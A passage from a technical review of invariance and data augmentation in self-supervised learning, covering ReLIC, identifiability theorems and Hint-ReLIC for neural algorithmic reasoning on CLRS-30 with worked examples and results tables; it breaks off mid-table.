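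If the original range contains f and the augmentation is outcome-invariant, the range from the augmented data also contains f. If the augmentation is only approximately invariant, changing f(x) by at most ε, the modeller widens the new range by ε on each side and keeps the part that overlaps with the original. This overlap still contains f and is never wider than the original range. The modeller has to supply both ε and γ, and the proof for approximate invariance covers only two models of confounding.

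On a version of the coloured digits, augmentation with small shifts, rotations and colour changes made the ranges 19% narrower on average and reduced their worst-case error by 35%. Also using the augmentation parameters as instruments raised these figures to 29% and 47%. The share of ranges that contained the true value fell slightly, from 99.3% to 98.9% with augmentation alone and 98.0% with the instruments added. For the optical device, the researchers replaced Gaussian noise with flips, quarter-turns and changes that add up to zero across the pixels, all of which preserve total brightness. These augmentations reduced the width and the worst-case error, sometimes by a factor of ten.

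The same approach works on economic data, where the invariance comes from theory rather than from how images look. If all prices and incomes double, demand for cigarettes should stay the same. Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues applied this to cigarette sales in 48 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 2019, using the cigarette tax as a possibly flawed instrument. They multiplied prices and income by the same random factor. With this symmetry imposed, the estimated effect of a neighbouring state's price on sales was clearly positive unless the instrument was badly flawed. This suggests that some smokers cross the border to buy cigarettes. They also cite two other works from 2026, one by Weinstein and Blei and one by Rabel and Runge, that go further and use symmetry as an assumption that can determine a causal effect exactly.

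## Can invariance be learned before the task is known?

The methods described so far learn from labelled examples, but modellers today often train a representation on unlabelled data and choose the tasks later. *Self-supervised learning* makes this possible by constructing a stand-in task from that data. ReLIC, the method of Mitrovic and colleagues that researchers later adapted to executing algorithms, adds an invariance penalty to such a task.

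In ReLIC's causal graph, content and style both cause the image, but only content causes the targets of later tasks. Intervening on style therefore leaves p(Y_t | C) unchanged for every task t, so the content would be an ideal representation. The graph also makes content and style independent, which rules out the cows and camels problem, where the landscape is correlated with the animal. ReLIC's main theorem does not need this independence assumption.

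### Telling each image from all the others

The stand-in task is *instance discrimination*, which treats every image in the dataset as a class of its own, so the label of image i is simply i. The network has to match an augmented version of an image with another augmented version of the same image. For a pair of augmentations a and b, it computes the probability that image i matches image j:

p_ab(j | xᵢ) = exp(φ(f(xᵢᵃ), h(xⱼᵇ))/τ) / Σₘ exp(φ(f(xᵢᵃ), h(xₘᵇ))/τ).

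Training then minimises

−Σᵢ Σ_ab log p_ab(i | xᵢ) + α Σᵢ Σ_ab,cd KL(p_ab(· | xᵢ), p_cd(· | xᵢ)).

The terms have the following meanings:

- xᵢᵃ is image i after augmentation a.
- f is the encoder, whose output is the representation. h is either the same network or a *target network*, whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's.
- φ scores similarity by passing both outputs through a small network, the *critic*, and taking their inner product.
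- τ is the temperature. Lower values make the probabilities more extreme.
- m runs over the images that serve as possible matches, including image i.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and α is the weight of the penalty.

The first sum is a *contrastive loss*, which rewards the network for matching each image with itself. The second is the invariance penalty, which compares the whole distribution over possible matches under two pairs of augmentations.

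Suppose a network compares a photograph of a cow on grass with three possible matches: the same photograph, another cow on sand and a camel on grass. Under augmentations that scramble the colours, the network gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Under augmentations that keep the colours, it gives 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15, because the camel's background now looks like the cow's. The contrastive loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22 both times. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.11, so the penalty is sensitive to the network's use of the background.

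### Why invariance carries over to coarser tasks

Any task divides a dataset into groups of images with the same answer. One task is a *refinement* of another if each of its groups lies within a single group of the other. For example, naming the breed refines the task of telling cats from dogs. Instance discrimination puts every image in its own group, so it refines every task on that dataset.

Theorem 1 of Mitrovic and colleagues concerns the second sense of invariance, the one about populations. If f(X) is invariant for a refinement Y^R under interventions on style, then it is also invariant for every task Y_t that Y^R refines. For any two styles s and s′, the proof runs:

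1. p^do(s)(Y_t | f(X)) = Σᵣ p^do(s)(Y_t | Y^R=r) p^do(s)(Y^R=r | f(X))
2. = Σᵣ p(Y_t | Y^R=r) p^do(s)(Y^R=r | f(X))
3. = Σᵣ p(Y_t | Y^R=r) p^do(s′)(Y^R=r | f(X))
4. = p^do(s′)(Y_t | f(X)).

Line 1 splits the probability by the answer to the finer task. Once we know that answer, f(X) adds no information about Y_t, because the breed determines whether the animal is a dog. For the same reason, p(Y_t | Y^R=r) is either 0 or 1 whatever the style, which gives line 2. Line 3 uses the assumption that f(X) is invariant for the refinement, and line 4 applies the first two steps in reverse for s′.

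The probability of a coarse answer is the sum of the probabilities of the fine answers it includes. Suppose that, given a representation, the animal is a poodle with probability 0.5, a beagle with probability 0.2 and a Siamese cat with probability 0.3 under every style. Then it is a dog with probability 0.7 under every style. The converse does not hold, because the probability of a dog would still be 0.7 if the poodle and beagle probabilities were swapped under another style.

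The theorem covers only the interventions for which the invariance holds, because its proof compares two interventions at a time. If training varies only the colours, the theorem does not cover a change of scenery. Mitrovic and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of augmentations cannot generate every style, and recommend using a large and diverse set.

The theorem does not show that the representation is useful, because a constant representation satisfies it too. The contrastive loss penalises constant representations, but that loss is not part of the theorem. The theorem also applies only to images in the dataset, because a new photograph has no instance label.

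Instance discrimination can even encourage a network to encode style. A particular patch of grass helps distinguish one photograph from thousands of others, so recognising it lowers the contrastive loss unless the augmentations alter the grass.

An appendix to the ReLIC paper gives a second argument, based on overlap between augmented images. Two photographs of stingrays may look alike after cropping and recolouring. If each photograph must have nearly the same representation as its augmented versions, the two photographs must also have similar representations. The appendix uses this to derive a bound on the error of later classifiers. But the derivation assumes that any two images are equally likely to overlap, so it does not explain why images of the same class should end up closer together than images of different classes. In the experiments, images of the same class did end up closer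 together, and ReLIC separated the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, better than two earlier methods.

### How well ReLIC worked

In 2020, Mitrovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on ImageNet without labels, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs. The main competitors were SimCLR, which uses a contrastive loss without a separate penalty, and BYOL, which has no contrastive loss and trains the network to predict a target network's output for another view of the same image. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ReLIC's accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR. ReLIC with a target network reached 74.8%, compared with 74.3% for BYOL.

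Two other test sets measure robustness. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the photographs. Its score, the *mean corruption error*, is a model's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an older network, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. ImageNet-R contains paintings, origami, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

| Training | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-R |
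|---|---|---|
| With labels | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| SimCLR | 87.5 | 81.7% |
| ReLIC | 76.4 | 77.4% |
| BYOL | 72.3 | 77.0% |
| ReLIC with a target network | 70.8 | 76.2% |

On ImageNet-C, ReLIC improved on SimCLR by 11.1 points but on BYOL by only 1.5. The gain over BYOL should be smaller if the penalty matters, because BYOL already minimises a squared distance between its outputs for two views, which Mitrovic and colleagues note is similar to a version of ReLIC's penalty. But they also tuned the size of ReLIC's critic, so the penalty may not explain the whole gain over SimCLR.

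On ImageNet-R, the network trained with labels made far fewer errors than any other. The augmentations probably missed much of the variation in style in this test, because cropping, blurring and recolouring a photograph do not produce styles such as origami.

Mitrovic and colleagues also added each method's loss to an agent that learned to play 57 Atari video games. The agent scored above human level in 51 games with ReLIC, in 49 with each of three other self-supervised losses, and in 34 with augmented images but no self-supervised loss. The last result suggests that adding a separate loss works better than augmentation alone, but it does not show how much ReLIC's penalty contributed, because the agent without a self-supervised loss also lacked the contrastive term.

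*Pushing the Limits of Self-Supervised ResNets* (Tomasev, Bica and colleagues, 2022) introduces ReLICv2, which keeps the two losses and changes the views. The researchers observed that contrastive representations retain more of the background than supervised ones do, so they trained a second network, without labels, to separate objects from backgrounds. Its training started from rough outlines that four hand-designed methods produced for 2,500 images. ReLICv2 uses this network to occasionally remove the background from an image during training. It also compares several large views of each image instead of two, and adds two small crops so that the representation does not depend on seeing the whole object.

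With a ResNet-50, ReLICv2 reached 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.8% for ReLIC and 76.5% for the usual supervised network. Tomasev and colleagues describe ReLICv2 as the first self-supervised method to beat this supervised baseline consistently across ResNets of different sizes. They did not compare it with a newer training recipe that had already improved the supervised ResNet-50. Because the penalty kept the same form, the gain over ReLIC probably came mainly from the richer set of views.

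### When training recovers the content

Theorem 1 assumes invariance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network trained on augmented pairs learns the content and nothing else. They say that a representation ĉ *block-identifies* the content c if ĉ = h(c) for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information in the content and no other information, though it may encode the content differently.

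In their model, the image is x = f_X(c, s), and augmentation replaces s with s̃. The theorem closest to practice concerns a smooth encoder g whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 in each of n_c dimensions, where n_c is the number of dimensions of the content. It minimises

E[‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²] − H(g(x)),

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. The theorem assumes that

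- each image determines its content and style, because f_X is smooth and has a smooth inverse;
- content and style are continuous, and every combination of their values has positive probability density;
- augmentation never changes the content, while every style variable has some chance of changing and can then take any value near its current one;
- the modeller knows n_c, has unlimited data and finds the global minimum.

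The proof first constructs an encoder that extracts the content and rescales it to a uniform distribution. This encoder gives both views in every pair the same output, and its outputs have the highest possible entropy, so no encoder has a lower loss. Any other minimiser must therefore also give both views the same output and have uniformly distributed outputs.

Suppose such an encoder depended on style. Some small change of style would then change its output, and by the third assumption, augmentation makes such changes with positive probability. The encoder would therefore sometimes give the two views different outputs, which is a contradiction. So the encoder depends only on content. A smooth function that turns the distribution of the content into a uniform one must also be invertible, so the encoder loses no content.

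Unlike ReLIC's graph, this model lets content influence style, and the theorem allows any statistical dependence between them that satisfies the second assumption. Animals can therefore be associated with particular landscapes, as long as every combination, such as cows on sand, sometimes occurs.

With enough images to compare, SimCLR's contrastive loss approaches the sum of an agreement term and an entropy term, much like the loss above. The theorem therefore suggests that, in this idealised setting, SimCLR would isolate the content without a separate penalty like ReLIC's. Mitrovic and colleagues cite Theorem 1 to support their claim that the contrastive loss alone does not guarantee generalisation, but Theorem 1 gives only a sufficient condition, so it cannot show that the penalty is needed.

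### What the experiments recovered

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. They measured recovery by R², the share of a variable's variation that the representation predicts. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for content. For style, it was 0.07 when the variables were independent but 0.80 when content influenced style, because a representation of content then also helps predict style.

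The rendered scenes mentioned earlier, with seven kinds of object, are a harder test. The kind of object never changes between views, so it should count as content under every augmentation.

| How the views differ | Kind of object identified | R² for background hue | R² for spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
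| Scene rendered with new positions and hues | 100% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

With crops alone, the network represented the background's hue perfectly, but a classifier could identify the kind of object no better than chance. Cropping doesn't change colours, so the network could easily match two views by colour. When colour distortion removed this shortcut, the kind of object became fully recoverable. This result helps explain why SimCLR relies on crops and colour distortion together.

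Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that this combination isolates the kind of object as the only content. Their results do not quite support this, because the representation also kept the spotlight's position, which was independent of the object. They acknowledge that image edits can break the assumptions. For example, colour distortion produces colour combinations that no rendered scene contains, and one edit often changes several style variables together.

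The number of output dimensions also matters. With too few, the network learned a mixture of only some of the content, and with too many, it used the spare ones to encode style, which raises the entropy. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, found that giving more weight to agreement between views keeps style out of the spare dimensions. On images of coloured shapes, SimCLR's representation predicted style with an R² of 0.75 under weak augmentations and 0.38 under strong ones. With the larger weight, R² was at most 0.08, and content remained fully recoverable. This result is a better argument for an explicit penalty than Theorem 1, since in practice nobody knows the right number of dimensions.

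### When later tasks disagree about style

What counts as style depends on the task, so it can't be known before the task is. For example, ignoring colour may help a model recognise a car but not tell species of flower apart. Eastwood and colleagues therefore keep the style in separate parts of the representation. One part must be invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others must be invariant to all but one. They prove that this recovers the content and each style variable separately if they are all independent of one another after augmentation. If content influences style, the augmentation has to replace the style completely rather than shift it slightly.

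Their results on ImageNet were mixed. When they used the output of the last layers, keeping the style improved average performance on 13 later tasks, although training from scratch with SimCLR lowered accuracy on ImageNet itself. Practitioners usually discard those layers and use the output of an earlier one. With that earlier output, fine-tuning an existing model to keep style brought only marginal gains, and training from scratch lowered performance on the later tasks.

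Another approach is to recover all the hidden variables. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) study a version of instance discrimination in which every image has its own vector of classifier weights. They assume that the hidden variables of images in the same class scatter evenly around a shared centre. The best network then recovers all the hidden variables up to a linear transformation. The resulting representation has the informativeness missing from Theorem 1, but it is not invariant, because it includes the variation within each class.

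Contrastive training may not recover every hidden variable when the augmentations leave some of them fixed. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, prove that the loss then favours representations that distort distances. Shrinking the variables that differ between views brings each pair of views closer together and only slightly reduces the overall spread of the representations. In simulations with three hidden coordinates, fixing one of them reduced the linear R² from about 1.00 to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the five ways of generating data. Encoders designed to reverse the process that generated the data still scored at least 0.88. The low scores are consistent with the result of von Kügelgen and colleagues, who guarantee recovery of only the content, which may be scrambled nonlinearly.

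Block identification can also leave the content variables mixed with one another. For example, a representation might contain the sum and difference of an object's horizontal and vertical positions, which hold the same information as the positions. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, separates the variables by using augmentation to jitter the content slightly around a fixed average. Each image has a recorded strength s, and the variance of the jitter might be eˢ horizontally and e²ˢ vertically. The ratio of the variances changes from image to image, so the sum and difference would be correlated in most images, while the true coordinates never are. Smith proves that this identifies each variable up to its scale and origin if the jitter is Gaussian and no two variables respond to the strengths in the same way. The method requires augmentations that target known factors.

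### When the views do not share all of the content

The results on content so far all assume that its exact or average value stays fixed for each image. But an animal in a video moves between frames in ways that are only partly predictable. Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance*, prove that training can still distinguish such a changing signal from style that is unrelated between frames. If the signal's random changes are Gaussian and training reaches the global optimum, the signal is a linear function of the representation, plus a constant. They checked the proof of their main theorem with Lean, a computer proof assistant.

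The theorem does not guarantee that the network will discard style when the representation has enough capacity to keep it. In one test on pairs of rendered scenes, lighting and background were the signal and the object was irrelevant. The most reliable version of the method recovered each signal variable with an R² of at least 0.94, but also retained one coordinate of the object's position with an R² of 0.64.

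Two other works extend block identification to data with several modalities, such as images and text. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) covers content shared by all the modalities, and *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) also covers content shared by only some of them. But according to a review, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), no theory yet covers cases in which the shared content can be recovered only by combining views. Ordinary crops can create this problem. If one crop shows a cow's head and another its legs, neither may be enough to determine the cow's whole shape, and a crop that misses the cow shows none of its shape.

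Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that existing theory poorly models heavy cropping, which is crucial to self-supervised learning in practice. They also cite evidence that later classification accuracy depends more on the choice of augmentations than on the choice of self-supervised method.

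## How does the method apply to the steps of an algorithm?

The rules of a classical algorithm, such as a procedure for sorting a list, fix which parts of the data matter at each step. One can therefore check whether an augmentation has left the content unchanged, which is usually impossible with photographs. *Neural algorithmic reasoning* studies neural networks that learn to execute such algorithms. A network that has learned an algorithm could become part of a larger system that works on raw data. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) gives the example of a route planner that takes account of changing traffic. The field also provides a strict test of generalisation, since a correct algorithm works on inputs of any size, while networks trained on small inputs often fail on larger ones.

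The main benchmark is CLRS-30, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built from 30 algorithms in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* (*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*, 2022). *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) still describes it as widely adopted. CLRS-30 represents every problem as a graph. In a sorting task, for example, each list item is a node, with a value between 0 and 1 that gives its position. In the original version, networks train on inputs with 16 nodes and are tested on inputs with 64.

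CLRS-30 also records *hints*, the intermediate states of an algorithm as it runs. Insertion sort inserts each item in turn into its place among the items before it. It changes [5, 2, 4, 3, 1] to [2, 5, 4, 3, 1], then [2, 4, 5, 3, 1], then [2, 3, 4, 5, 1] and finally [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The hints for each step are a pointer from every item to the one before it, a marker for the position the algorithm has reached and a marker for the slot it has just filled. Every correct sorting algorithm produces the same final list, so only the hints distinguish insertion sort from the others.

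Hint-ReLIC builds on the network from *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022). At each step, an *encoder* turns the input and the current hints into vectors. A *processor* updates each node's vector using messages from all the nodes, keeping only the largest value in each coordinate of those messages. A *decoder* then predicts the next hints, which the network uses in its next step. With 64 nodes instead of 16, each node receives four times as many messages, so it is more likely that some irrelevant node supplies one of the largest values.

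Ibarz and colleagues already used one valid augmentation, replacing evenly spaced position values with random values that keep the same order. They did this because a network could come to rely on the spacing, which is about a quarter as wide in a list of 64 items as in a list of 16.

Networks are usually trained with hints by penalising them for predicting the hints wrongly, but this doesn't ensure that the network follows the algorithm. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard CLRS-30 model on insertion sort and decoded its answer after every step. By the fourth step, the answer was a sorted list for 32 of 64 inputs, although insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for each of them. The loss on the hints hardly fell during training, but the loss curves cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in the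 original benchmark, so longer training might have improved the hint predictions.

### Different inputs with the same next step

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) use hints differently in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, is based on the observation that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many different inputs.

Their example is bubble sort, which compares neighbouring items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Starting from the left of [2, 1, 3], it compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. It does the same on [2, 1, 5, 3], because the added 5 comes after the first pair. On [2, 5, 1, 3], it compares 2 with 5 and leaves them in place. Inserting a 5 after the 1 is therefore a valid augmentation for the first step, but inserting it between the 2 and the 1 is not.

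An augmentation can also be valid for one step and not for the next. After swapping 2 and 1, bubble sort compares 2 with 3 in the original list but 2 with 5 in the augmented list [2, 1, 5, 3]. In a photograph of a cow, by contrast, the features that count as content stay the same.

### A causal graph for one step

Bevilacqua and colleagues describe each step with a causal graph. The *snapshot* X_t is the full state of the execution at step t, such as the partly sorted list, and X_1 is the input. Two variables produce the snapshot:

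- X_t^s is the content, the part that determines the next step and so has to stay the same.
- X_t^c is the style, the part that one can change without affecting the next step.

At the first step of bubble sort on [2, 1, 3], the content is the pair 2 and 1, and the style is the 3. At the second step, the content is 2 and 3, and the style is the 1.

A snapshot has hints for many nodes or pairs of nodes, so the graph uses an index I_t to pick out one of them. The variable Y_{t+1} is the value of that hint after the step. For example, if the hint records which items bubble sort is considering for a swap and I_2 = 4, then Y_3 records whether item 4 is one of them after two steps. Arrows run to Y_{t+1} from X_t^s and I_t but not from X_t^c. It follows that, for any two values x and x′ of the style,

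p^do(X_t^c=x)(Y_{t+1} | X_t^s) = p^do(X_t^c=x′)(Y_{t+1} | X_t^s).

Mitrovic and colleagues use this condition for images. Here it applies to a single step of the algorithm, and an intervention on the style can also enlarge the input by adding nodes.

In the cows and camels example, style was misleading because of a confounder, the country. In an algorithm, earlier steps can have a similar effect. During bubble sort's first pass, the item moving to the right is always the largest so far, so the items to its left, which are style, carry information about the content. But Bevilacqua and colleagues are mainly concerned with size. Each step of bubble sort compares two items, which leaves 14 irrelevant items in a list of 16 and 62 in a list of 64. A network trained on lists of 16 can fit every example without learning to ignore 62 items.

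The network receives the whole snapshot, but the graph treats content and style as unobserved because nothing in the data marks the two items that matter. Similarly, an image classifier receives every pixel but no outline of the cow. Someone who knows bubble sort can tell content from style, and Hint-ReLIC gives the network some of that knowledge through the choice of augmentations.

### The loss on a depth-first search

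Depth-first search explores a graph by moving from each node to its unvisited neighbour with the smallest index, and going back when none is left. The *parent* of a node is the node from which the search first reached it. In Bevilacqua and colleagues' example, the search is about to enter node 4 from node 2, so the next hint will record 2 as the parent of 4.

The augmentation adds nodes with larger indices and connects them to node 4. The search can't reach them before it enters node 4, so the parent of node 4 is still node 2. If an added node were instead an unvisited neighbour of node 2 with an index below 4, the search would visit it before node 4, and the augmentation would be invalid.

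To predict the parent of node 4, the network computes a representation of each pair (4, u), where u is a candidate parent. The loss compares the representation of (4, 2) in the original graph with the representations of pairs in the augmented graph. It should be similar to the representation of (4, 2) in the augmented graph, which is called the *positive*. The *negatives* are the augmented graph's pairs (4, u) for every other node u, including the new nodes, and their representations should be dissimilar to that of the original (4, 2).

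In general, the loss at step t is

−Σₓ Σᵢ Σ_ab log [exp φ(f(xᵃ, i), f(xᵇ, i)) / Σ_{j≠i} exp φ(f(xᵃ, i), f(xᵇ, j))] + α Σₓ Σ_ab,cd KL(p_ab, p_cd).

Here x is a snapshot, xᵃ is that snapshot after augmentation a, and f(x, i) is the representation of the hint with index i, such as (4, 2). The index j runs over the alternatives. The function φ scores similarity as in ReLIC, but it also includes division by the temperature, 0.1. The second term is ReLIC's invariance penalty, with a weight α of 1. In practice, Bevilacqua and colleagues use one augmented version of each input and compare it with the original in both directions.

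Suppose that the original graph has four nodes and the augmentation adds nodes 5 and 6. The positive pair (4, 2) has a score φ of 3, and the negatives for candidates 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6 have scores of 1, 1, 0, 2 and 0. The contrastive term is then −log(e³/(2e + e² + 2)) = −0.30. The new node 5 contributes about half of the sum in the denominator, because the network represents it as a plausible parent. If training reduces its score to 0, the term falls to −0.87. (It can be negative because the denominator leaves out the positive pair, unlike in ReLIC.)

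Hint-ReLIC's negatives are other possible answers to the same question about the same graph, while ReLIC's are other images. Choosing the positive also requires the recorded hint, which identifies 2 as the parent, so Hint-ReLIC is not fully self-supervised in the sense of learning without labels.

Some hints have the same value at several nodes. Depth-first search, for instance, colours nodes to record whether it has visited them. In this case, Bevilacqua and colleagues use only nodes with a different colour as negatives, because otherwise the loss would push apart the representations of nodes in the same state.

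The network still learns the final output from labels. The paper is less clear about whether training also keeps the ordinary loss on hint predictions. The main text describes the new loss as a replacement for it, while an appendix describes the contrastive and KL terms as additions to the base model. Hint-ReLIC also adds a reversed copy of every pointer hint, so each node has a record of which nodes point to it.

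### Augmentations for each family of algorithms

Bevilacqua and colleagues tested Hint-ReLIC on 17 of the 30 algorithms, using the augmentations in the table. They call an augmentation *exact* if the algorithm would take the same steps on the original and augmented inputs over the period that the loss compares.

| Algorithms | What the augmentation adds | Steps that the loss compares | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
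| Articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, topological sort (all based on depth-first search) | Nodes with larger indices and random links to one another, all connected to the node the search is entering | Up to a sampled step | Yes |
| Bellman–Ford, breadth-first search, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Dijkstra, Floyd–Warshall, Kruskal, Prim | A separate random graph whose nodes have larger indices | The whole original execution | Yes |
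| Insertion sort | Items at the end of the list | The whole original execution | Yes |
| Bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort | Items at the end of the list | The whole original execution | Only approximately |
| Binary search, minimum | Random numbers at the end of the list, other than the one sought | The whole original execution | Only approximately |

Building a new augmentation for every step would take a lot of computation, so the general procedure draws one step at random from the execution, builds an augmentation that is valid at that step, and uses it for all the steps up to that one. For algorithms based on depth-first search, the program draws only from steps at which the search enters a node for the first time. The augmentation attaches its new nodes to that node, so they cannot affect earlier steps. The search may visit them afterwards, so the loss ignores the later steps.

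For the other graph algorithms, adding a disconnected graph usually doesn't affect any step, because no path leads to it from the original nodes. Kruskal's algorithm seems to be an exception, although Bevilacqua and colleagues list its augmentation as exact. It considers all edges in order of weight, so it would process some new edges before some of the original ones unless every new edge was heavier. It would still choose the same edges from the original graph, but at different steps.

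Appending items to a list doesn't change the earlier steps of insertion sort, because the algorithm reaches the new items only after it has sorted the original list. In bubble sort, appended items can change the earlier steps. On [2, 1, 3], working from the left, the third step starts a new pass by comparing 1 with 2. On [2, 1, 3, 0], the third step compares 3 with 0. Hint-ReLIC still uses the original list's steps for the longer list. Bevilacqua and colleagues argue that this teaches the network to ignore items that don't contribute to the current step. But the 0 does contribute to the third step on the longer list, so the loss penalises correct behaviour there. They accept such errors to keep the augmentations simple, and expect that more tailored ones would work better.

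The approximation probably matters less for the searching algorithms, because the loss compares a hint that appended numbers don't affect. This hint is each item's predecessor in the list, and it stays the same during the search. Appending numbers does move the middle of the list, where binary search begins, and may leave the list unsorted. Ibarz and colleagues had turned the predecessor hint into an input because a network that predicted it could overfit to its fixed training values. Bevilacqua and colleagues made it a prediction again so that they could apply their loss to it.

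### What the theorem adds, and what it leaves unproved

Theorem 4.1 of Bevilacqua and colleagues applies the ReLIC theorem to one step of an algorithm. If the representation f(X_t, I_t) is invariant under changes in X_t^c for a refinement of Y_{t+1}, then it is also invariant for Y_{t+1} itself. The refinement is the task of distinguishing every hint from every other, and the proof is the same as for images. Here, though, the two interventions may produce inputs of different sizes. Given the same value of an invariant representation, the next hint has the same distribution whether there are 14 irrelevant items or 62.

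The theorem assumes that the representation is invariant for the refinement and does not show that minimising the loss makes it so. A penalty with a weight of 1 allows some dependence on style, and it covers only training inputs and their augmented versions. The theorem therefore establishes less than Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a proof that Hint-ReLIC improves generalisation beyond the training distribution.

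The theorem also doesn't show that invariance to small additions extends to large ones. Its assumption covers every possible value of the style, whereas the augmented inputs have at most 17 nodes, one more than the largest training input. A network that ignored irrelevant items until there were more than 20 of them would satisfy the invariance condition on all of these inputs but could still fail with 64 nodes. Adding one item at a time connects inputs of every size, like the chains of transformations in the theory of Wang and colleagues, but that argument needs invariance at every step, and training covers only the first few.

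The content can grow too. In the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths, a node's next distance depends on all of its neighbours, and a node in a large graph may have more neighbours than any node in training. Adding a separate graph does not prepare the network for this, because the original nodes keep the same neighbours.

In *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) give an example of how this kind of gap can cause failures. They trained 23 copies of a network to perform breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from a starting node one link at a time, on graphs with at most 16 nodes. Six copies reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs, yet on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes they marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them.

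This network received each node's number of neighbours as an input, which breadth-first search does not need. The failures disappeared when the researchers held that input at a typical value, or when they added 200 densely connected graphs to the training set. They did not test Hint-ReLIC, which might not have prevented the failures because its augmentation for breadth-first search would not change this input for any original node. Holding the input constant would not prevent all such failures either, since some of the benchmark's standard networks failed in a similar way without receiving it.

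*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a guarantee holds for every input size. The paper studies networks that pass messages along the links of a graph and learn an algorithm's numerical result, such as the length of a shortest path. The proof needs a measure of distance under which every possible input, however large, is close to some input in a finite training set. It also needs limits on how fast the correct answer and the network's answer can change with that distance. A penalty on the network's weights enforces the limit on the network's answer.

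Suppose that neither the network's answer nor the correct answer changes by more than 2 per unit of distance between inputs, that every input lies within 0.01 of a training example, and that the network's error on each training example is at most 0.005. Its error on any input is then at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.005 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.045. Hint-ReLIC has no comparable limit on how fast the network's output can change, and its training inputs are random samples that were not chosen to be close to every larger input. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard networks of this type cannot learn some algorithms at all, whatever the training data.

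### What the modeller has to know

The network receives no information about which part of a snapshot is style, so the person who designs the augmentations has to supply it. Bevilacqua and colleagues compare this to choosing augmentations for images. They point out that simple knowledge is often enough and that one augmentation can serve many algorithms, as the separate graph does for seven of them. Their program never runs the algorithm on an augmented input, but somebody must understand the algorithm well enough to predict its behaviour, and the training data must include the algorithm's hints.

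The alternative is to change an input at random, run the algorithm on it, and keep the change only if the next step stays the same. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest this for future work and note that it would take a lot of computation. It would require access to the algorithm but no knowledge of what counts as style, and it could find exact augmentations for bubble sort or quicksort. Photographs have no equivalent test because no program gives the right answer for an edited picture.

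The amount of computation depends partly on how many random changes fail the test. A list of 16 items has 17 places to insert a new one. If bubble sort works from the left, inserting at any of 15 of these places leaves its first comparison unchanged. If all 15 comparisons in the first pass must stay the same, the new item can only go at the end, so random insertion fails 16 times out of 17.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova use knowledge about the problem rather than about a particular algorithm. Any sorting method that compares items takes the same steps on [2, 1, 3] as on [20, 7, 31], because the items are in the same relative order. Their training therefore encourages the network to represent corresponding items similarly at every step, without using hints. The same idea works for finding a minimum, for binary search and for *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the nodes of a graph at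 the lowest total weight. This avoids the work of designing hints and lets the network find its own procedure, such as one that handles many items in parallel. However, both inputs in a pair have the same size, so the network isn't trained to ignore additional items.

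## Does it make learned algorithms work on larger inputs?

Hint-ReLIC was more accurate than Triplet-GMPNN on larger inputs for 15 of the 17 algorithms that Bevilacqua and colleagues tested. Hint-ReLIC builds on Triplet-GMPNN, a network by Ibarz and colleagues, which Bevilacqua and colleagues retrained for the comparison. Each result is an average over three training runs of 10,000 steps. Bevilacqua and colleagues do not state the input sizes, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, who compared their own results with these, trained on inputs with 4 to 16 nodes and tested on 64, as is usual for CLRS-30.

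The score is *micro-F1*, which for sorting is the share of items whose predecessor the network identifies correctly. A network can score high and still get few complete answers right. If it identifies 95% of the predecessors correctly in lists of 64 items and its errors are independent, it sorts only about 4% of the lists without error.

The table gives scores for six of the algorithms and the average over all 17. It includes the variants Bevilacqua and colleagues used to find out what caused the gains. Reversed pointers are the extra hints that record which nodes point to each node.

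| Algorithm | Base network | Base network with reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC without reversed pointers | Hint-ReLIC without the KL term | Hint-ReLIC | No hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 49.1% | 77.2% | 89.4% | 95.2% | 68.5% |
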